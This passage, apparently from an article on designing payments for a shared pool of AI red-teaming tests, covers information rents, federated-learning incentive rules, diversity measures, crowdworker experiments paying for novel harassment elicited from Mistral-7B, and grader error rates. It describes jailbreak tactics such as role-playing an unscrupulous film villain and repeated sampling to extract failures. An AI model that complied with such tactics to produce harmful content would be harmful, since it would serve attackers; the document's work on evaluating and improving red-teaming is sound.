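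The operator can't simply offer both deals, because a low-cost B would choose to make two tests for $300 and earn a $120 profit rather than make three for no profit. It will make three only if doing so is at least as profitable as taking the deal meant for a high-cost B. The high-cost deal pays $150 per test, $60 more than a low-cost B spends, so each test the operator adds to that deal raises the price of the low-cost deal by $60. This extra pay is an information rent, which a low-cost B earns because the operator can't see B's costs.

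Let n_L and n_H be the number of tests in the low-cost and high-cost deals, and V(n) the value of n tests. The high-cost deal has to pay 150n_H, and the low-cost deal has to pay 90n_L + 60n_H. The operator's expected gain is

½[V(n_L) − 90n_L − 60n_H] + ½[V(n_H) − 150n_H].

Moving the rent into the second bracket gives

½[V(n_L) − 90n_L] + ½[V(n_H) − 210n_H].

The operator should therefore treat each test from a high-cost B as if it cost $210. It still buys three tests from a low-cost B but only one from a high-cost B, because a second test is worth only $200. The best menu offers B $330 for three tests or $150 for one. A low-cost B makes $60 from either deal, so adding a dollar to the three-test deal would make it choose that one. A high-cost B would lose $120 by making three.

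The operator can present this menu as a price list, with $150 for the first rare test and $90 for each of the next two. B doesn't have to report anything. Unlike a flat price, the listed prices fall as further tests become less valuable.

Economists call the adjusted figure a virtual cost. When costs vary continuously, it is

c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that a contributor's cost is at most c, and f(c) is the probability density at c. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $90 to $150, the formula gives 2c − 90, and the best price list is $150, $145 and $95. As *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) explains, this is Roger Myerson's theory of auctions in reverse: a seller picks the bidders with the highest adjusted values, and a buyer picks the suppliers with the lowest adjusted costs. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) applies the same theory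 to data. Provided that virtual costs rise with actual costs, its best mechanism never buys more samples from a seller who reports a higher cost.

### What this does to rare material

Under the standard remedy for hidden costs, the operator therefore buys less from high-cost contributors. In the example, the operator turns down a second test that would be worth $200 and cost $150. This is a serious drawback for a pool because people who can find rare failures often have expensive time.

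The funder gains little by changing the original quantities. If it kept them and offered to buy three tests for $390 or two for $300, the tests would be worth $305 more than the payments on average, compared with $310 under the best menu. But the average surplus, which includes B's profit, would be $365 instead of $340. A funder that mainly wants good tests could reasonably accept the higher payments.

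The result also depends on the probability p that the operator assigns to B having a low cost. The adjusted cost of a test from a high-cost B is 150 + 60p/(1 − p).

| Operator's estimate of the chance that B's cost is $90 | Adjusted cost of a test from a high-cost B | Tests the operator buys from a high-cost B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $165 | 2 |
| 50% | $210 | 1 |
| 80% | $390 | 1 |
| 90% | $690 | 0 |

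An operator who is nearly sure that B's costs are low offers at most $90 per test. If the operator is wrong, the pool gets no rare tests.

Finding a rival supplier can be worth more to the operator than investigating what a contributor spends. Suppose a second specialist could make the same rare tests, also at $90 or $150 with equal odds, independently of B's cost. The operator would buy three tests if either specialist had low costs and one if neither did. Its average gain would rise from $310 to $370, compared with $365 if it learned B's exact cost instead.

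But the rival must be able to make the same tests, and a diverse pool most needs tests that few people can make. For those tests, the operator has to narrow the range of possible costs. It could use separate price lists for different groups, such as physicians and students, based on what each group usually earns. If it knew that B's cost was either $130 or $150, the adjusted cost of a high-cost test would drop from $210 to $170, and the operator would buy the second test after all.

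### Reimbursing contributors whose data differ

Contributors can also differ in the data they have and the data they need. Most research on this comes from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without handing over their raw data. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, each participant wants a model that works on its own kind of data, and only that participant knows exactly what kind that is.

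One of the paper's examples shows why diverse contributions are valuable. Alice mostly sees one kind of case and Bob mostly sees another, but both need a model that handles both kinds. If Bob's kind makes up 2 per cent of Alice's data, she needs about 50 samples on average to find one, while Bob can supply one almost immediately. One sample from each person is usually enough to cover both kinds. Yet it is also a Nash equilibrium for Bob to contribute nothing while Alice keeps collecting samples until she has seen both.

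A planner could prevent this by assigning quantities. Participants report what kind of data they have, and the planner calculates how much each should contribute. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, so the planner uses an approximation. It then pays each participant

cost per sample × number of samples + a constant.

The paper calls this rule pay-what-you-contribute (PWYC). The payment cancels the cost of contributing, so a participant cares only whether the shared model meets its needs. Reporting truthfully guarantees that it will, so truthfulness is a dominant strategy.

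PWYC closely resembles the reimbursement scheme that A could exploit, except that the planner already knows the cost per sample and participants report only what data they have. According to the paper, contracts, posted rates or metered computing can fix the cost in advance. That is plausible for labelling images, but much less so for red teaming, where the hours needed to find a failure vary widely.

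The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, no other rule works. The proof covers payments that a participant's own report can affect only by changing the quantities the planner assigns. Because an approximate plan has some slack, a participant can sometimes change its report slightly and be assigned one sample more or one fewer, while still having its needs met. If the extra sample paid more than it cost, the participant would adjust its report to get the larger assignment, and if it paid less, to get the smaller one. Pay must therefore rise by exactly the cost of each sample. The proof covers only two participants, so it leaves open whether larger groups have other options.

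PWYC doesn't balance its budget, but the planner can recover some of the money by making the constants negative, which amounts to an entry fee. A participant will pay no more than it would have spent collecting enough data alone. Since that amount depends on data only the participant can see, the planner has to keep the fee low enough that participants will still join. An outside tester with no model to improve would pay no fee. With a constant of zero, it would also earn no profit and have no reason to care which tests it made.

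### Charging the users

*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two rules under which participants' payments to one another sum to zero, so neither rule needs outside money.

One rule gives each contributor a total benefit equal to its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to total value over every order in which the group could have formed. This rewards duplication, even though it sounds fair. If A and B submit the same common test, worth $160, each adds $160 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of $80. B would therefore spend $60 on a copy that adds nothing to the pool.

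Alkarmi and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, data have diminishing returns, so extra data are especially useful to small groups, which the Shapley value includes in its average. At any equilibrium where everybody contributes something but less than the maximum, at least one participant contributes more than it would under any plan that maximises total welfare. When participants' data differ, some may also do worse than they would alone. In a simulation with three participants training a model to read handwritten digits, raising the cost per sample from 0.001 to 0.01 made some of them better off leaving. The Shapley rule still produced slightly higher accuracy than the alternative, but lower total welfare.

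That alternative, the externality mechanism, reimburses each participant's costs and charges it for the data it receives, at a price per unit equal to its own marginal benefit. Economists call these individual prices Lindahl prices. In the earlier example, each of the five users would pay a fifth of a test's cost, which is $6 for a common test and $18 for a rare one. Each user would want three rare tests, because the third is worth $20 to them and the fourth only $10. They would also want three common tests, because the third is worth $8 and the fourth $4. Each user would therefore pay $72, and the total of $360 would exactly cover the costs of A and B.

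Setting quantities and payments is easy when all users benefit equally. When they don't, each has a reason to understate its benefit to get a lower price. To address this, the mechanism has every participant propose quantities and prices for the whole group, and bases each participant's price only on what the others propose. At every Nash equilibrium, the plan maximises total welfare, and no participant does worse than it would alone, as long as no one's data harm anyone else's model.

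The result requires at least three participants to benefit from each contributor's data, so it wouldn't cover a specialist whose tests concern a feature that only two labs offer. Participants also may not find the equilibrium even though it exists, and Alkarmi and colleagues leave a procedure for reaching it to future work.

The mechanism can also look unfair. In one calculation with unequal data, one participant received 39 per cent more than its Shapley value and another 20 per cent less. Competing labs might object even if they all gained.

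### Asking less of those who would leave

A pool also needs upkeep, because tests leak and age. *Collective Upkeep* (Madsen and Shmaya, 2025) models a shared machine that keeps breaking and that its users repair with effort instead of money. The paper's main application is recommendation systems, which need some users to try new products, but a pool that needs new tests works similarly.

A user's payoff is its benefit times the share of time it uses the working machine, minus its cost times the share of time it spends contributing. If the designer could compel people to take part, only users with a cost below some threshold would contribute, and they would do so whenever the machine was broken. Users with low costs who don't benefit much would rather leave than contribute this much. If they are free to leave, the designer does better to reduce their contributions until staying is just worthwhile.

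In one of the paper's examples, there are equal numbers of three kinds of user.

| User's benefit | User's cost | Contribution under compulsion | Payoff | Contribution when free to leave | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 73% of the time | 1.75 | 71% of the time | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 73% of the time | −0.40 | 57% of the time | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | none | 0.80 | 29% of the time | 0 |

Users with a benefit of 4 would leave the compulsory scheme. The designer reduces their load and makes up for it by asking the highest-cost users to contribute as well. As a result, the machine works slightly more often, 28.6 per cent of the time instead of 26.7 per cent. But total welfare falls, because some of the repairs now come from people who find them more costly. (These figures require a breakage rate of 11/6. The paper prints 5.5, which doesn't satisfy its own balance condition when each group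 is a third of the population.)

Quotas based on cost alone can therefore drive useful contributors away from a pool. A lab with plenty of cheap material but little need for other contributors' tests should get a smaller quota than it would based on cost alone.

The designer can set such quotas only if it knows each user's benefits and costs. If it knows only how these vary across the population, it needs at most two membership levels. One gives full access in return for the maximum contribution, and the other gives limited access in return for a smaller one. The limit on access keeps users who value the machine highly from choosing the smaller contribution, and some users don't join at either level.

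In a second example, all three users have a cost of 1, and their benefits are 5, 1 and 0.1. Their payoffs total 1.55 when they must take part, 1.07 when they can leave, and 0.80 when they can leave and the designer doesn't know their preferences. In that last case the machine works 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when users must take part. Repairs are interchangeable in both examples, so the model can help an operator set the total workload but not decide which tests to ask for.

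### What the operator must know and who pays

| Scheme | What the operator must know | Who funds the payments | Does the budget balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and colleagues | Everyone's costs and the noise in the data | Nobody | No money changes hands |
| VCG | What the tests are worth | Operator | No; payments to a sole source can equal the tests' whole value |
| Menu for a sole source | What the tests are worth and how likely each cost is | Operator | No, but tests are worth more than the payments in the example |
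| PWYC | Cost per sample | Operator, partly through entry fees | Not in general |
| Shapley payments | What every combination of contributions is worth to each participant | Participants | Yes |
| Externality mechanism | Neither costs nor benefits, if participants find the equilibrium | Participants | Yes |
| *Collective Upkeep* | Each user's benefits and costs, or how they vary across users | Nobody | No money changes hands |

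The schemes that balance their budgets assume that contributors also use what they pool. Outside testers mostly don't, so somebody else has to pay them. In the VCG example, five labs could cover the $540 by paying $108 each for tests worth $196 to each of them. If one lab expected only $80 of benefit, it would refuse, and the other four would have to pay $135 each. Charging each lab according to its benefit would keep all five paying, but the labs would then gain by understating that benefit, just as testers gain by overstating their costs.

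## Measuring diversity and paying for it

The payment rules so far assume that the operator knows what each further test item is worth, such as $160 for the first common test and $80 for the second. In practice, the operator receives text and has to work out how much each piece adds to the pool. Contributors will look for the easiest way to raise whatever number it uses to measure this.

### Four measures and how to satisfy them without new substance

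Suppose a tester finds that one trick, asking the model to answer as a film villain without scruples, works on many models. The trick is worth paying for once, but the tester would like to be paid for it fifty times.

The simplest measure of diversity is coverage of a list of risk categories, such as fraud, weapons, self-harm and harassment. The operator counts the tests in each category and pays for new ones where there are few. Contributors can understand this rule, and the operator can publish the counts without revealing any tests. But a tester can reuse a prompt that asks the model to play a villain, changing only the subject from fraud to weapons. If a single repair to the model would block that prompt on every subject, the tester has filled several categories with one weakness. Testers also earn nothing for finding a kind of failure that isn't on the list.

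Text embeddings make a list unnecessary. An embedding is a row of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One widely used embedding model from OpenAI produces 1,536 numbers per text. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An item's novelty is then its distance from the nearest item already in the pool. Rewording an item changes its embedding a little, and changing its subject changes it a lot, so fifty villains who discuss fifty subjects look like fifty discoveries. A tester who can see the score can also keep rewording until it rises.

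The operator also has to decide which text to embed. In 2024, Rehse and colleagues proposed rewarding either a new input that makes a model misbehave or a new kind of misbehaviour. An operator that embeds only outputs will pay almost nothing for ten unrelated attacks that all extract the same dangerous recipe, because their outputs are nearly identical, although a developer may need ten repairs to stop them. It will pay well for one attack that extracts ten recipes, because the ten outputs differ.

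Novelty scores of this kind also depend on timing, because an item is likely to have a closer neighbour once the pool has grown. An operator can avoid this by judging the whole set at the end, for example by the average distance of its items from their centre. But a contributor can raise that average by copying whatever lies farthest out. Ten items at positions 1 to 10 on a line have an average distance of 2.5 from their centre, while five copies at position 1 and five at position 10 have an average of 4.5. The second set therefore scores almost twice as high, although it contains only two distinct items.

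A fourth possibility is to measure how much the operator learns from an item about a model's weaknesses. The operator keeps a statistical model that uses features of a test, such as its language, topic and attack technique, to predict how badly an AI system will behave, and pays for items that make those predictions less uncertain. This comes closest to the purpose of a pool, because another test with a villain adds little once the operator can predict the results of such tests. But the operator needs the right features. Contributors who label their own items can call the villain a new technique, and if a program derives the features from the text, rewording changes them. The operator may also pay for useless information. Nobody knows how a model will respond to a page of random symbols, so the first such page would make the predictions less uncertain without revealing a weakness that matters.

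All four measures reward submissions for being different, which makes the submissions harder to check by peer comparison. The measures also leave out how much harm a failure could do, so the operator has to add that separately.

### When self-interest produces the right mix

*Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) studies the fourth measure when each contributor chooses what to sample. In its example, national cancer registries pool data on rare cancers, but each registry cares mainly about its own population.

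Every observation has the form

y = θ · x + noise,

where x is a row of numbers describing the condition under which somebody collected it, and θ holds the unknown weights that everyone wants to estimate. In red teaming, x could describe a kind of test and y the severity of the model's answer. If contributors collect wᵢ observations under condition xᵢ, the information matrix is

M = Σ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The inverse of M describes the remaining uncertainty. For a test of kind x, the variance of the predicted answer is xᵀM⁻¹x, which is large when x resembles nothing in the pool.

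To compare two pools, the operator has to turn the matrix into a single number. Statisticians commonly use five criteria.

| Criterion | What the operator tries to do |
|---|---|
| A | Minimise the sum of the variances of the estimated weights |
| D | Maximise the logarithm of the determinant of M, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty |
| E | Minimise the variance in the direction about which least is known |
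| G | Minimise the largest prediction variance across all conditions |
| V | Minimise the average prediction variance across all conditions |

Each contributor applies the criterion to the conditions it cares about, subtracts its costs, and collects the data that makes the result largest. Everybody receives a model trained on all the data. Huang and colleagues prove that if each observation costs every contributor the same, the D-criterion always leads them to the best mix for the whole pool. They also show that under each of the other four criteria, self-interested contributors sometimes collect the wrong mix.

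The D-criterion works because private and shared gains coincide. A little more data of kind x raises the pool's score and the score of the contributor who collects it at the same rate, xᵀM⁻¹x. Under the A-criterion, contributors count only the part of the improvement that concerns their own conditions.

Suppose three contributors can each sample one kind of test. The first tests role-play, described by (1, 0, 0). The second tests role-play combined with a second language, described by (0.87, 0.5, 0). The third tests images, described by (0, 0, 1). Separating the effect of the second language from that of role-play takes a lot of data on both of the first two tests. With 30 observations, the best split under the A-criterion is 12, 12 and 6, and the variances of the estimated effects add up to 0.83. But the contributors care only about predicting results for their own kind of test, so they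 collect 10 observations each, and the variances add up to 0.90. Under the D-criterion, the equal split they choose is also the best one for the pool.

The loss in this example is small, and the theorem doesn't establish how large it can be in other cases. The theorem also requires equal costs, but A and B have different costs in the earlier example.

The D-criterion is still useful to an operator that pays cash, because it implies a price. Adding one item of kind x raises the score by

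log(1 + xᵀM⁻¹x).

Suppose items in one category give no information about other categories. The next item in a category then adds log 2, or about 0.69 units, if the pool already holds one, but only about 0.01 if it holds 100. An operator that pays $100 per unit would offer about $69 in the first case and $1 in the second, so contributors would have a strong reason to look for items in categories where the pool has few.

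Rescaling the features doesn't affect these prices, so nobody can raise their pay by measuring a feature in different units. It also means that an operator that cares more about weapons than about rude jokes can't express this by giving weapons a larger number in x, and has to multiply the price by a separate severity weight instead.

### Getting contributors to supply enough

Contributors may collect too little even if they collect the right mix. Huang and colleagues show that if two contributors can sample the same conditions, the one with higher costs collects nothing in equilibrium. A contributor also collects nothing if its conditions lie well within the range that another contributor samples.

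Their remedy starts with the plan that produces the most information while leaving nobody worse off than working alone. A contributor that delivers less than its share then receives results based on only a fraction of the pooled data:

γ = exp(−c × shortfall / r).

Here c is the contributor's cost per observation and r is the number of independent dimensions in the conditions it cares about. Under the D-criterion, losing this much data costs the contributor exactly c × shortfall, the same amount it saved by collecting less. It also loses the information in the missing observations, so it does best to deliver its full share. If every contributor does so, none receives degraded results.

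The plan is very demanding. Suppose two labs want to learn about the same condition and each observation costs 0.1. A lab's payoff is the logarithm of the number of observations it can use, minus what it spends.

| Arrangement | Observations in total | Payoff of each lab |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab works alone | 10 each, not shared | 1.30 |
| Labs share freely and split the work equally | 10 | 1.80 |
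| Best plan for the two labs together | 20 | 2.00 |
| Plan with the most information | 54 | 1.30 |

The penalty scheme gets more than five times as much data as free sharing, but the labs end up no better off than if each had worked alone. A lab that delivered 10 observations instead of its 27 would receive results based on about 19 per cent of the data. An operator could use the same penalty to enforce the 20-observation plan, which would give the labs a much better reason to join.

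To set either plan, the operator must know each contributor's costs and which conditions they can sample. The analysis also assumes that contributors submit honest data and that costs rise in proportion to quantity. Huang and colleagues warn that the result for the D-criterion may not hold for other kinds of cost. The penalty works only if contributors want the pooled results and cannot obtain a better copy, which may require encryption. It therefore gives outside testers no incentive, and the operator would have to rely on the cash price for them.

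### Two experiments on paying for novelty

Testers paid for novelty must both make the model fail and do so in a new way. Rehse, Valet and Walter tested whether people can manage this in two experiments, registering their predictions and main analyses in advance. Their unfinished draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025), mentions both "over 200 participants" and recruitment of 521 and 554 people. Walter gives the larger figures throughout a later, fuller account, so the results here come from that account unless stated otherwise.

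The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see upsetting content. They answered five questions to check that they understood the rules, then held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an old, small model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. They could use any approach. The median participant took a little over half an hour.

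After every answer, an OpenAI moderation tool scored the text for harassment from 0 to 1. The system also gave the answer a novelty score from 0 to 1, based on the distance between its embedding and that of the nearest earlier answer by anyone in the same group. It excluded answers from the current chat so that people could refine an idea without penalty.

The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus for the most harassing answer in each chat. The other group saw both harassment and novelty scores and earned a bonus for the answer with the highest product of the two. The researchers expected this group to produce more novelty-weighted harm, as measured by that product, but it produced less than the control group.

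| Average score | April, pay for harm | April, pay for harm × novelty | July, pay for harm | July, pay for harm × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harm | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty pay barely changed novelty, but it lowered novelty-weighted harm by about a fifth in both experiments. The p-values for that drop are 0.025 and 0.037, but they come from one-sided tests in the direction opposite to the registered prediction. Two-sided tests give weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.074. The evidence that harassment fell is stronger, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

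Participants responded to the novelty score by writing messages that were more spread out than the control group's. The difference was statistically clear in both experiments, but the average distance from the centre rose by only 0.3 per cent in April and 0.2 per cent in July. The model's answers, which were what the researchers paid for, showed no clear gain in spread.

An analysis of tactics suggests that the novelty score measured the wrong thing. GPT-4.1 labelled what participants had tried in each chat. In April, average harassment ranged from about 0.2 for some of the most popular tactics, such as insults, to more than 0.5 for asking the model for more or nastier examples. Novelty stayed between 0.33 and 0.43 whatever the tactic, so a tester who found a better way past the safeguards would have gained almost no novelty. People paid for novelty also used slightly fewer tactics per chat,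 2.8 instead of 3.2 in April and 3.0 instead of 3.2 in July.

### What the July experiment changed

People on novelty pay might have tried less hard in April because their bonus was multiplied by a novelty score from 0 to 1, which could lower it but never raise it. To rule out this explanation for the April result, the July experiment used a score from 1 to 2. This guaranteed those participants at least as much as they would have earned for the same answer in the control group.

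It also changed which answers paid best.

| Answer | Harassment | Novelty from 0 to 1 | Score for pay in April | Score for pay in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but familiar | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Milder but new | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The milder answer earned slightly more under the April rule and much less under the July rule. Doubling novelty from 0.35 to 0.70 would have doubled the bonus in April but raised it by only 26 per cent in July. The July experiment therefore tested a weaker novelty incentive at higher pay. To test the April incentive at higher pay, the researchers could have kept the original scale and multiplied the bonus by about 2.7 to offset an average novelty of 0.37. They also judged the July results on the original 0-to-1 scale, which differed from the score they had paid for.

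This makes the July fall in harassment more puzzling. In April, testers could reasonably give up some harm for novelty. In July, a tester who gave up a fifth of the harm would have needed roughly twice the usual novelty to earn the same bonus, yet harassment still fell by more than a fifth. Lack of effort doesn't explain the July fall either, because the two groups sent nearly the same number of messages per chat that month. In April, the group on novelty pay had sent fewer, 8.5 compared with 9.3.

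Walter attributes the fall to divided attention. This is supported by the fact that people on novelty pay usually got less harassment out of the model even when both groups used the same tactic. In April, chats that tried to get the model to promote violence averaged 0.23 for people on novelty pay and 0.35 for the other group. However, the researchers didn't measure attention directly, and a single novelty score gave people little help. They could learn from it that an answer was familiar, but not where they might find an unfamiliar one.

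According to the 2025 draft, Rehse and colleagues got more novelty-weighted harm per unit of bonus in April by paying for novelty than by paying for harm alone. The bonus formula largely explains this, since they paid the control group for harm whether or not it was new. In July, the novelty group delivered less per unit of bonus than the control group. Participants also received a fixed payment, so savings on bonuses would reduce the total cost by a smaller proportion.

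The results may not carry over to a professional pool. The participants were crowdworkers, the model was weak, and harassment is only one kind of failure. A chemist looking for dangerous instructions might cope better with two goals. In the experiments, the better-paid half of participants produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harm. Some of that gap is inevitable because the researchers divided people by earnings, but novelty pay didn't beat harm-only pay in either half.

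### Requiring a minimum level of harm

Many answers from people paid for novelty were almost harmless. An operator would reject those, so the researchers also compared only the answers above a minimum harassment score. The figures below show the average novelty-weighted harm of the remaining answers.

| Minimum harassment | April, pay for harm | April, pay for harm × novelty | July, pay for harm | July, pay for harm × novelty |
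|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| 0.75 | 0.381 | 0.387 | 0.365 | 0.383 |

Novelty pay now looks better. Its advantage was statistically significant at the three lower thresholds in April and at the highest one in July. Average novelty by itself was significantly higher in seven of the eight comparisons.

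This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a harm floor works, because no participant in either experiment worked under one. The pay rule also influenced which answers cleared the threshold, so the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. If novelty pay made weaker testers fail more often, the remaining answers would look better even if nobody had improved. The averages also leave out how many answers remained, which matters to an operator trying to fill a pool.

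A severity floor would at least simplify the task. With a minimum of 0.5, the milder answer in the example above would earn nothing, so a tester would first have to get the model to fail badly enough and could then look for variety. Walter recommends setting such thresholds before paying for novelty, and suggests that operators might start with broad exploration and try to elicit harm afterwards. But testers have little reason to exceed the floor if only novelty raises their pay after that. The operator could keep a separate bonus for severity, though this would bring back some of the complexity.

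### Quotas and prices by category

An operator can also steer testers without a novelty score. In the earlier example, a flat price produced a surplus of at most $160 because each contributor could fill its own quota with the same common tests. Suppose the operator instead pays $91 for any accepted test but takes only three common and three rare tests in total, whoever makes them. It then gets the right six tests for $546. The surplus is $620 if A makes the common tests and B the rare ones, $530 if B fills all six places first, and $500 if C does.

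Limiting the total number of tests in each category therefore solves most of the problem in this example, even with a crude price. The operator still has to choose the right limits and set a price high enough for somebody to make the rare tests. The limits also favour the fastest contributors. Three versions of the film villain can take all three places in a category, so the operator needs some check for duplicates. Contributors may also split one test into several to fill more places.

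If the operator doesn't know what price will fill a category, it can raise the price until contributors come forward. Suppose both prices start at $20 and rise by $20 a week until the places are full. If contributors sell as soon as the price covers their costs, A fills the common places at $40 and B fills the rare ones at $100. The operator pays $420 in total. C stays out because its earnings wouldn't cover its $300 participation cost.

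Contributors may wait for a higher price. A can't wait long, because B would start making common tests at $80. But if B knows that nobody else is likely to make rare tests, it can hold out for more. The operator should announce a maximum price no higher than the tests are worth, and it may have to accept an empty category. Even then, the operator can see from the price which tests are hard to get and where to recruit.

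A small diversity bonus, such as the 5 or 10 per cent in the pay scheme for the multilingual test *INCLUDE-2.0*, is much weaker than either of these tools. Since every paid contributor gets at least 5 per cent, covering more than two subject areas raises total pay by only about 4.8 per cent, or $24 for 800 questions at the base rate of $0.60.

At some points, the scheme pays more for volume than for diversity. The base rate rises to $0.65 once a contribution exceeds 800 questions, and the higher rate applies to the whole contribution. The 801st question therefore adds about $43, even if it covers the same subject as the other 800. The bonus also depends on how many subjects one contributor covers, whether or not the collection needs them. Somebody who supplies only geography, which ended up with 133 questions, gets a lower bonus than somebody who covers history, biology and law, which have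 more than 15,000 questions each.

The finished collection is very uneven. Language and linguistics has 28,000 questions and journalism has 47, and the five largest of the 29 subjects make up about 43 per cent of the total. The pay scheme may not have caused this. The questions come from existing exams, which are more plentiful in some subjects, and part of the collection came from public sources. Contributors could also choose co-authorship instead of money. No comparison group worked without the bonus, so its effect is unknown.

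How an operator divides its money can also matter. In an experiment on eliciting ideas from employees, *The Creativity Contest* found that splitting a fixed sum into more prizes brought in more ideas per person, but the ideas were less novel. Many small payments for test items could have the same effect, although the experiment involved a different task.

### What the instructions ask for

Instructions cost almost nothing to change and, unlike a novelty score, can tell testers where to look. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied widely. Some only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined it in detail.

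The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each one for three areas of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used every version against five models, and another AI model judged whether each attack had worked. This gave 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
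| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names a specific harm | 17.3% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The area of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the model under attack. A typical change of area shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of model. The effect of more specific instructions varied by area. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded most often when the instructions named a specific harm, but for threats to people's autonomy, they succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. On the Mistral model that Walter and the other two economists used, the success rate for autonomy threats fell from 23.8 per cent with the broadest instructions to 9.7 per cent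 with the most specific.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. All versions of one original exercise shared these features, and there were only five originals, so something else about those exercises could explain the difference. Feffer and colleagues used no human testers and measured success rather than diversity. Examples may help testers succeed by giving them something to copy, which would make the pool less varied.

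An operator could assign testers different parts of the search, such as particular risks, languages or techniques, and pay each of them for severity alone. Each tester would then have one goal, as the control groups in the novelty experiments did, and the assignments would provide the variety. The operator would still have to let some testers choose their own targets, because it can't assign a kind of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

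## Checking contributions that are hard to verify

The operator has to decide which submissions deserve payment. Running an item shows how often a model fails it, but not whether the harm is realistic, whether somebody else wrote the item first, or whether the contributor kept its best material for another buyer.

### Running the item again

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one transcript of a failure proves little. If a prompt makes the model fail with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is

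1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

One published attack made 392 tries per prompt. With that many tries, a prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much repetition matters. They sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times to the model Llama 2 7B, with no attack added, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study, with a different grader, had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attacks on the same model.

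A contributor can take advantage of this without faking anything. Someone who tries 1,000 weak prompts once each, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, will collect about ten genuine transcripts of failures. The operator should therefore ignore transcripts, run every item a fixed number of times at published settings, and base payment on the failure rate. In 20 runs, about eight of those ten prompts would produce no failures. Twenty runs are too few to rank good items, though, because one that works half the time can easily produce anywhere from 6 to 14 failures.

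The operator should also test each item on several models, including some that the contributor couldn't try beforehand, to check whether only one of them fails. But the models used to select items will then look worse than they are. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two equally good models that each solve half of all tasks. If a test set keeps only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second 0%. An operator can avoid this by using one group of models to select items and comparing a different group on them.

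A result that repeats reliably may still not be a safety failure. One of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also read the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. Rerunning the harmless requests would only show the operator that the model answers them.

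### Grading the answers

Twenty runs on five models produce 100 answers per item, so software has to grade most of them. It needs a rubric that defines what counts as harm, and researchers often don't write one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none.

They then ran eight graders on the same answers from two older Llama models and compared the results with one author's labels for 1,040 answers. Four other studies compared an automated grader with people. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used two safety experts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) focused on answers that were hard for its grader. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) covered ordinary as well as harmful answers, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026)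 tested AI agents that remember earlier tasks.

| Study and grader | Human-checked sample | Harmful answers the grader missed | Harmful verdicts that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: Llama Guard 3 | 1,040 | 6% | 31% |
| Same: search for refusal phrases | 1,040 | 15% | 40% |
| Same: HarmBench classifier | 1,040 | 44% | 18% |
| Same: OpenAI Moderation | 1,040 | 73% | 78% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | 6% |
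| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 618, mostly hard cases | 31% | 15% |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 5,000 decisions | 52% | 77% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 1% | 39% |

The samples differ too much for a ranking, but they show that an operator can't assume a grader's error rate is low, or even know whether it errs by being too lenient or too strict. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when few answers are harmful. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* was right in more than 93 per cent of its 5,000 decisions, but it missed over half of the 146 harmful answers. Most of the answers it missed presented the harmful content as education or explanation.

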